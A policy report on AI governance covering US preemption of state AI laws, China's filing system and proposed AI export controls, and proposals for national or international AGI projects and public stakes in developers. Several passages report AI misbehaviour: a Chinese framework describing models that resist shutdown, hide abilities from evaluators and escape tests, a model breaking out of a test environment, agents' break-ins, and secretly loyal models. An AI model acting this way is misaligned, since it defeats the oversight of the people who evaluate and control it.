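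No federal statute overrode state AI laws as of late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel state laws without Congress. A court can still strike down a state law that conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, so the task force could succeed in some cases.

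The original FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which make up most of SB 53. It would replace them with compulsory audits and a power for the commerce secretary to stop models in an emergency, neither of which SB 53 provides. If the secretary was willing to use that power, the bill would restrain developers more than the state rules it displaced, whereas a ban on state laws with no federal replacement would only remove restraint.

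On 19 November 2026 one of the bill's sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed making it a floor, so that more protective state laws would survive. This would protect the public if the federal regulator is lax, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want. Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, wants one standard for all 50 states because conflicting rules are especially expensive for small businesses. That concern applies less to frontier laws, which exempt most small businesses. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia, the Utah legislator, criticised a proposed federal provision that would pre-empt state laws for three years, calling that period "a lifetime in AI".

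*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They still need some Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new AI rules. If every member voted, overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Trahan may nevertheless advance her stronger version of the FRONTIER Act without its Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November.

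## How does China combine state direction with commercial AI?

In China, unlike in Europe or the United States, a developer must complete a filing with the state before it opens a chatbot to the public. Most Chinese developers are owned by private investors rather than the state. Alibaba, Tencent and Z.AI are listed companies, while DeepSeek and Moonshot are start-ups. The government steers them through rules, money, computing power and private conversations.

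### From filing to launch

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the filing system under interim rules from August 2023. According to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026), the rules require an assessment and a filing for AI services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. These requirements cover almost any public chatbot.

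1. The company tests the model and writes a safety assessment.
2. It files the algorithm with the central CAC and the AI service with the CAC's provincial office, a "dual filing" that Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe.
3. Officials review the service. In the city of Beijing this takes two months on average, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).
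4. Once the filing is complete, the company can launch. It must show users the model's name and filing number.

A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model only has to register it with the local office.

A 2024 technical standard set the pass marks for the tests. Reviewers had to find at least 90% of sampled answers acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every delicate subject. Most of the 31 risks on the test list concerned political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights. The standard only told developers to pay attention to biological weapons, malicious software and models that deceive people.

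Filing is more than notification, because regulators act against products whose companies have not filed. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) calls the system a licensing regime. The system does not cover a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

The local offices that handle AI model filings also want local companies to succeed. Beijing officials announced that the city had 216 filed models, the most of any in China, at a press conference about making it a leader in the digital economy. Chinese coal mines became deadlier under local supervisors who had a stake in their output. For AI, however, the central regulator still completes each filing.

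### Correction after launch

In June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operators of Zhumengdao, an app whose users chat with invented characters, to a meeting about vulgar content the characters had produced. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI regulation, also describes guidance on when providers should report failures themselves. They should immediately report a serious breach of "core socialist values" if, for example, it happens five times in 24 hours or affects more than 10,000 users.

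Regulators also run campaigns against many products at once. The first phase of a 2026 campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Most of these must have been small or unfiled, because fewer than 1,600 services and apps had completed filing or registration by the end of June. The campaign shows that officials can act against many minor offenders, which is easier than stopping a leading developer.

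Human-like AI companion services in China face additional rules from July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* explains that a provider must assess a service's safety before launch and again when it reaches 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users. The second assessment is sensible because a service can pass its first review and cause harm only once it has many users.

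### Which dangers do the rules cover?

China's rules are strictest about the content a model produces for the public, and newer and looser about what a model could help someone do or might do by itself.

| Danger | What the state asks for | Legal force by late 2026 | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Tests before filing, and filtering afterwards | Binding | Regulators remove products |
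| Deepfakes | Visible labels, plus hidden ones in the file's data | Binding since September 2025 | Major platforms label AI content |
| Human-like companions | Assessments before launch and as the service grows | Binding since July 2026 | One such service filed in September and October |
| Hacking | No export of the most dangerous tools | Draft, but exporters must already register | Several developers reduced their models' abilities |
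| Loss of control | Ways to detect, block and undo an agent's improper actions | Government policy, with a compulsory standard in preparation | No public case |
| Biological weapons | Attention to misuse | Guidance | No public case |

Chinese officials take loss of control seriously on paper. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, describes models that refuse to shut down, hide their abilities from evaluators, and break out of tests into real systems. It warns that AI has begun to improve itself and raises the question of whether people will be able to foresee and control the result. But it also calls innovation and development the "first priority", and on catastrophic risks it contains only a commitment to work towards shared guidelines.

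The framework is not law. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a yardstick that regulators can measure a company against, in a state television interview reproduced in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The policy on AI agents that three government bodies issued in May 2026 is firmer. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and says users should keep the final decision over what an agent does.

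Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. They agreed to test their models for dangers but did not define a level of danger at which they would stop. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and the research group Concordia AI published warning levels and red lines for hacking, biological threats and loss of control. These thresholds are closer to the American safety frameworks than the 2024 commitments were, but other developers have no duty to follow them.

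### Money, chips and quiet advice

The state can influence a company long before the company files a model. In January 2025 a national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. According to the Cairo Review, the government also pushes state-owned companies to build computing centres, and it plans to buy and lease computing power. A developer that depends on these centres, or on state-owned customers, has good reason to listen to officials even when no rule applies.

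Chips are scarce because the United States restricts exports of the best ones to China. China's computing capacity for AI still grew by 177% in the year to June 2026, according to an official report summarised in 聯合新聞網's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026). By then a cluster of 100,000 domestically made chips was operating.

Private investment also matters. AI companies and projects in China attracted about 250 billion yuan ($35 billion) of investment in the first half of 2026, almost twice the total for all of 2025. This is less than half of what Anthropic raised in its share listing, so Chinese developers have less to spend and need more help from the state.

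Officials also advise companies in private, which can restrain them without a published rule. Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* cautions that the account rests on three unnamed sources and that it was unclear whether any limits would follow. A formal proposal came in October.

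### Has filing held back deployment?

Official figures suggest that the filing system lets many services through. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reports that the number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 by 31 October 2026, plus 955 registered apps. These are counts of services, and one developer can file several. More than 700 million people in China, over half the population, used generative AI by the end of June 2026.

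A two-month wait hurts Chinese developers less than it would hurt an American one, because their domestic rivals also have to wait and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In the launch game, filing is a common rule with little foreign competition, so a company that waits loses few customers.

Chinese models have also come close to the American frontier in some uses. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking for one kind of programming, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). One ranking is a narrow measure, and the gap in training computation is wider. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that, as of October, the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Colville's *CAICT Warns of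 a Robotics Bubble* puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at around 10²⁶, five times as many.

### Why open release limits the state's control

Kimi K3 and many other leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download them. This has helped their developers gain users and trust abroad, but it has cost them some revenue.

Releasing a model openly also weakens every later form of control. Officials can make a company switch off an app like Zhumengdao, but they cannot recall downloaded copies of an open model. Anyone with a copy can retrain it to remove its refusals. Nobody sees what they ask it to do, and the developer cannot make them install a safer version. TC260 lists the inability to repair every copy at once among the faults of open models.

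This has already had consequences. In October the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute, but it did not attack outside companies.

Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one from Z.AI to investigate the July break-in by OpenAI's agents because American models, which had tighter restrictions, were less useful for the work. Blocking open releases would remove this benefit along with the risk, so governments would do better to target specific dangerous abilities.

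### The export proposal of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would ban exports of six, including AI that is very good at writing and running malicious code, escaping test environments and copying itself. Exporting the other 17 would require a licence. This second group includes frontier models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or rank among the world's top ten on certain measures.

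China's commerce ministry gives safety as a main reason for its proposed export controls on AI, in an explanation reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), but the controls have wide exceptions. Foreign customers could still use a restricted model over the internet, though this is not a serious gap because the developer can watch for misuse and cut them off. The exception for open-source releases is more troubling, because they would get automatic licences almost as soon as the company applied, even though an open release is the hardest kind to reverse. The controls would also not apply to anything already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final.

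The proposal was still a draft on 17 November, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), though companies already had to register exports of the listed technologies. Export controls also don't stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it inside China.

Developers changed their behaviour before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their newest models. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights. In August, Z.AI had reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before making the model open. These steps count as restraint because each company gave up some usefulness, users or time, though none has said how much. The motives are mixed, however, as Alibaba had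 already kept a top model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

### Steering without ownership, or growth first?

On one reading, China can restrain its developers whenever it wants to without owning them. The Cairo Review argues that a takeover could drive away the engineers and competition that make these companies useful. It expects Beijing to try tighter licences, control of computing power and direct instructions first, and to consider nationalisation only in extreme cases, such as a war or an indispensable company that defied the state. Several developers cut back in November, within weeks of a proposal that did not yet bind them, which fits this reading. The state has also shown that it will impose large costs on companies. It reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded start-up that had moved to Singapore, though it did so to keep control of technology,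 not to prevent an accident.

On the other reading, Beijing will hesitate to use these powers against severe risks because it wants growth and fears falling behind the United States. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in Chinese policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen control to help companies grow when they feel technologically weak and tighten it again when they feel strong. The export proposal, three months after Kimi K3's success, fits this pattern. But a weak economy now favors looser control, and the control that returned in earlier cycles was mostly ideological.

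Rivalry also affects how Chinese leaders interpret warnings from abroad. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, the state newspaper China Daily described Altman and Musk's support as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. The same month, Alibaba announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, at least twice the size at which the October draft would require a licence.

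*A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (Lu, 2026) describes a Chinese strategy that spreads AI through industry instead of relying entirely on having the most capable model. A government with that strategy would lose less by delaying a frontier model, which is a reason to expect less racing. However, Alibaba's plans suggest that at least some developers are pursuing both industrial adoption and frontier models.

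The first reading is well supported for political content, where the state has enforced strict rules while hundreds of millions of people took up AI. For hacking, the evidence is recent and rests mainly on what companies did under pressure. Beijing is not publicly known to have stopped a major developer's training or release over biological weapons or loss of control, so the second reading remains plausible for those risks. None of this shows how other authoritarian governments would behave, since few have China's large home market or many competing developers.

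Much of the relevant evidence is not public. The CAC announces completed filings but does not disclose how many it refused or what changes it required. China has not proposed placing independent evaluators inside developers, so outsiders know little about the models that companies use internally or the accidents they have had. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese laboratories were deeply involved in military work, but an American official claimed in 2025 that DeepSeek was helping China's armed forces. If officials privately told a company to hold back a dangerous model, the public might see only a late release or a model released without its weights, and would not know whether the company or the state made the decision.

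## Would a single national or international project do better?

China's government can put pressure on many developers at once, but those developers still compete with one another and with American companies. Some researchers want to go further and put the most advanced work into a single project, so that one authority decides how fast it proceeds. Most of their proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) defines as AI that performs as well as the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental tasks. Nobody has set up such a project, so the case for it depends on theory and on evidence from older projects.

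### Five proposals

Three of the proposals draw on historical examples. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together. Intelsat was an organisation of governments that owned the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI.

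Two newer designs give companies a larger role. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes that the United States, its democratic allies and the leading companies pool their money and chips. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) would leave AGI development to one or more companies whose shares people and governments around the world could buy.

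| Proposal | Owner | Funder | Release authority | Route to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National project (Manhattan Project) | One government | Taxpayers | That government's leaders | None in the original |
| International laboratory (CERN) | Member governments | Member governments | A council of members | None in the original |
| Joint enterprise (Intelsat) | Governments and private investors, with 52% for the US | The same investors | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding countries | The project sells access |
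| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | Governments, companies and large investors | The US government, after consulting its partners | Direct access, or licensed sellers in each country |
| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Private investors and state funds | The company, unless its host government objects | The company sells access |

A national project or an AI version of CERN would have to invent a way to serve customers. It might also have little reason to do so, since taxpayers would cover its costs.

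### What would one Western project change?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research nonprofit, asked in 2024 what would happen if the United States and its allies merged all their AGI development. They expect less racing within the West, because the merged project would have no Western rival. But teams inside it could still race one another, and laws could slow separate companies without merging them. The gain from merging is therefore smaller if the alternative is several well-regulated developers than if it is an unrestrained race.

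How a merged project would affect racing with China depends on the size of the American lead. A country that is far ahead has more room to slow down later, so pooling Western chips could reduce racing by speeding up the American side first. However, China might merge its own developers in response, or try to delay the American project, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the merged project. And a government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

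A single project could be more secure because it would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and a strong motive to steal them. They also point out that the government could protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves.

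They worry most about concentration of power. A single project would have no Western rivals with the expertise to expose its misconduct, and no commercial need to sell its best models. Its leaders would also work more closely with the president than the heads of several companies could. Someone inside might find it easier to give a model a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. At the extreme, a few people with sole control of very capable AI could use it to seize power.

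Rules could require a single project to share access and submit to outside checks. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would last once the project was powerful, because leaders can reverse a policy more easily than they can escape competition. They consider the overall effect of centralising very unclear, but their tentative best guess is that it would do more harm than good.

That guess depends partly on their view that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in return for a better chance of stopping. Hadshar and Davidson also say they would be wrong if governments could secure only one project, if regulation failed to restrain several developers, or if China could not keep up with a merged American effort.

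Events since 2024 have affected both sides of the argument. Hadshar and Davidson thought regulating several Western developers was "pretty feasible", but Congress passed none of the main bills it considered in 2026. Meanwhile, Chinese models have come close to the best American models in some uses, so a Western project might not have enough of a lead to pause safely. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon adds to the worry about concentrated power, because a merged national project would leave no separate company to refuse the armed forces and challenge them in court.

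### The case for one authority that can stop

Supporters of a single project can reply that each additional developer adds another chance of a dangerous release. If five independent developers each have a 2% chance of such a release in a given year, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, compared with 2% for a single project that is equally careful.

A single project also needs only one decision to stop. Bostrom sets out, without endorsing it, the argument that a developer with no close rival could pause at a critical level of capability to test more safeguards. In the launch game, an owner of both developers would lose 6 by delaying both models and 8 by launching both, so it would test them without any outside rule.

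These advantages shrink if foreign competitors remain, and disappear if the merged project is much less careful than the companies it replaces. In the example with five developers, a merger would increase the danger if the single project's risk exceeded 9.6%. This could happen if officials hurried the project for military reasons, or if its staff shared a mistaken belief and had no rival to challenge it.

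Separate developers can also expose one another's problems, as when OpenAI's disclosure in July helped reveal Anthropic's break-ins. A sole developer would lack this check, though an outside inspector could partly replace it if the government did not classify the evidence.

The power to stop is useful only if the people who hold it are willing to use it. The older projects give some evidence on this, though their purposes were very different from those of a company that sells AI.

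### The Manhattan Project continued without its first rival

The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, fearing that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Belfield writes that the government put much of the project's money into a secret account. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, could claim scarce materials ahead of almost anyone else. According to Bostrom, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and Harry Truman did not learn of it until Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president.

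The Manhattan Project continued after Germany, the rival that had prompted it, surrendered in May 1945. In June a group of its scientists urged the government to demonstrate the bomb before using it. The United States tested a bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August without such a demonstration. The war with Japan explains much of this, and a peacetime AI project would face different pressures. But the case shows that a project can outlive the race that justified it if its owner finds another use for the product.

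Secrecy shielded the Manhattan Project from public debate but did not keep out spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who joined the project from Britain, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. The project also had no customers, and commercial nuclear power came later, under the Atomic Energy Commission. The project is therefore evidence that one government can build a dangerous technology quickly, but it offers little guidance on how to sell that technology widely or restrain it.

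### CERN shares costs but has little to sell

Twelve European governments founded CERN in 1954, when particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for universities and small countries to build alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council. Members could decide on one machine at a time. Belfield recommends the same approach for AI, with governments paying for a larger computing centre only after a smaller one has succeeded.

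CERN publishes its physics research, and its members lose little when other countries read it. An international AI laboratory would have to keep its weights secret. Bostrom doubts that it could easily do so with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection. He also notes that creating the laboratory would not remove its competitors. Unless governments banned other frontier projects, it would add one more developer to the race.

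CERN has faced a small test of caution. Before it started its largest accelerator in 2008, some people feared that the machine could create dangerous black holes. A group made up mostly of CERN's own physicists reviewed the question and found no danger, so CERN went ahead. Their reasoning appears sound, but the episode does not show what CERN would have done if the review had been less reassuring, or whether its member states would have accepted the loss of a machine they had already paid for.

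### Intelsat sold a service for governments

Intelsat is the closest parallel to the commercial side of a frontier AI project. In the early 1960s the United States wanted to build a global satellite network before the Soviet Union did, and to keep the telephone company AT&T from monopolising it. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with some government influence. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half its shares and the public owned the other half. Each group had six directors, and the president appointed three more.

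Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat. Its members invested money and paid for the service, and in return they received profits and technical information. Comsat managed the network and hired other companies to develop the technology.

Intelsat gave each member votes in proportion to its expected use of the network, which it estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1%, and the rules guaranteed it at least 50.5%. That majority was enough for ordinary decisions, but fourteen kinds of important decision also needed support from other members with 12.5% of the votes.

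For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so with their support the United States could eventually overcome European opposition. Forethought's history of Intelsat notes that, in practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent by 1969. It kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. A new agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and began moving management from Comsat to Intelsat itself, a process that took until 1979.

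National and regional satellites then took some of Intelsat's business, and fibre-optic cables took more in the 1990s. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to support Intelsat, and members privatised it in 2001. Intelsat shows that governments can jointly own a widely used commercial service, but its later history suggests that they may stop supporting one once competitors appear and the political reason for it fades.

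Intelsat provides almost no evidence about restraint, because its members did not have to withhold a satellite that might cause a catastrophe. Intelsat also started before private companies had built a global network, whereas an AI project would have to absorb or compete with companies that already have hundreds of millions of users.

### What would an Intelsat for AI control?

Forethought's 2026 plan would give the United States 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions alone. Major decisions, including whether to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The plan suggests nine founders, so any four could block a release, a much stronger veto than Intelsat's smaller members had.

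The plan does not list training runs among these major decisions, so the United States might be able to order the training of a more dangerous model without its partners' consent. As another check, the founders' leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres. The switches are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the project. Using them to settle an ordinary dispute about safety would be risky, since shutting down a data centre could also cut off customers.

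Members would have to ban frontier training outside the project. The project would then hire one or more existing developers and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. It would aim to get far enough ahead of other countries that it could slow down at dangerous moments. This is a gamble, because it would bring powerful AI sooner in return for a pause that the members might later refuse to take.

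### Partnership or open investment?

Belfield's allied partnership would probably leave decisions to the US government and give allies and companies a right to be consulted. Partners could also withdraw, which gives them some leverage because the project would need chips from Taiwan and chip-making equipment from the Dutch company ASML. But withdrawal would do more to hinder the next model than to stop the current one, so it is weaker than a vote on each release.

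Belfield compares his proposed allied AI project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which American allies shared the costs and received different levels of access. The F-35 programme became notorious for delays and overspending. He thinks an allied project would be more legitimate and safer than a private or purely national one, but harder to set up than either. He considers outright nationalisation very unlikely, partly because buying the companies at market prices would cost trillions. Anthropic alone was worth roughly $2 trillion when it listed its shares.

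Bostrom's open global investment model is much closer to what already exists, especially since investors can now buy shares in Anthropic. The host government could still block products, or stop development until a company met safety standards. Foreign governments could buy shares too, which might give them less reason to race against the company or sabotage it. Bostrom leaves open whether there would be one company or several.

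He argues that this would also spread ownership more widely than a national project. He measures the spread with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If all Americans owned equal shares of a national project and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership. But owning shares does not necessarily bring control, as Anthropic's structure shows.

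The investor protections Bostrom proposes could also make restraint harder. He suggests keeping some data centres, and perhaps model weights, in other countries to discourage a government from seizing a company. A regulator that wanted to stop a dangerous model might then need help from several governments. He also hopes that powerful shareholders would resist nationalisation, but they would also have reason to resist a long and costly pause.

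A government can centralise the decision to stop without leaving only one seller of AI. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then gives many private companies access to models slightly behind its best. The companies could adapt these models and compete for customers. Alternatively, separate developers could keep training their own models but need approval from a single body before training a significantly more capable one. This would preserve more of the existing industry and keep rivals who could expose the body's mistakes or favouritism.

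### Should the public own shares instead?

A government could also take part ownership of a private developer and leave its managers in charge. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill to do this in June 2026. OpenAI has suggested a much smaller stake. The government's purchase of shares in the chip maker Intel is a precedent.

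| | Sanders's bill | OpenAI's proposal | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public stake | 50% | 1% to 5% | 9.9% |
| How the government gets it | A one-time tax, paid in shares | A donation | It paid $8.9 billion |
| Control over the company | A commission could block decisions | Not disclosed | No board seat |
| Status | Introduced in June 2026 | Under discussion in July 2026 | Agreed in August 2025 |

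Sanders's bill would cover companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reports that the shares would go into a fund worth an estimated $7 trillion, which would pay out 5% a year, or more than $1,000 for each American. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns at most 10% of any listed company.

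The bill would give the public control as well as money. According to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*, Sanders planned for the government to hold voting shares and have equal representation on each company's board. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* describes a seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, that could block decisions it expected to harm the public. Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes Sanders as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

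OpenAI had talked with White House officials for more than a year about donating a stake in the company, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, describe a version where Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI would each give up 5%, together worth about $800 billion at current prices. They consider both this and Sanders's plan too small for the country's financial needs, but their argument is about public revenue, not safety.

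Neither plan had produced an agreed stake in OpenAI or Anthropic when TIME asked Trump about the idea in the autumn of 2026. He answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. A source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. TAG24 gave Sanders's bill virtually no chance of passing.

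Such a stake would fit the administration's wider policy. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving shares or rights to acquire them, worth about $30 billion in total. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of these deals is untested. The Intel stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, so the government can gain or lose a great deal as a shareholder.

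### Shareholder, customer and regulator

Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, notes that the proposal to give the government a stake in OpenAI raises questions about regulatory conflicts. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose $7 billion on paper. The government already has some interest in developers' profits because it taxes them, but with a share price, officials would see the loss the same day.

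A government with a stake in only one developer would also have a reason to favour it. If restrictions on Anthropic raised OpenAI's value by 2%, a government that owned 5% of OpenAI would gain $1.4 billion. Equal stakes in all the leading developers would remove much of that temptation, but the government would then have more to lose if they all slowed down. Sanders's annual payments could make voters reluctant to support a slowdown too, because their own income might fall when the commission blocked a profitable model.

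As a customer, the government may also want a model quickly or without the usual limits, even if a careful launch would make its shares worth more. A small stake without votes would do little to settle such disputes. A 50% stake with board seats would give the government influence over internal decisions that export controls do not cover, such as when to begin training.

Public ownership does not have to prevent restraint. France's nuclear regulator, which is independent, closed reactors at state-owned EDF. In the United States, however, the same department, Commerce, took Fable 5 offline and negotiates share deals with chip companies. If it also managed a public stake in AI developers, the officials deciding whether to block a model would work for the department that stood to lose money if they blocked it.
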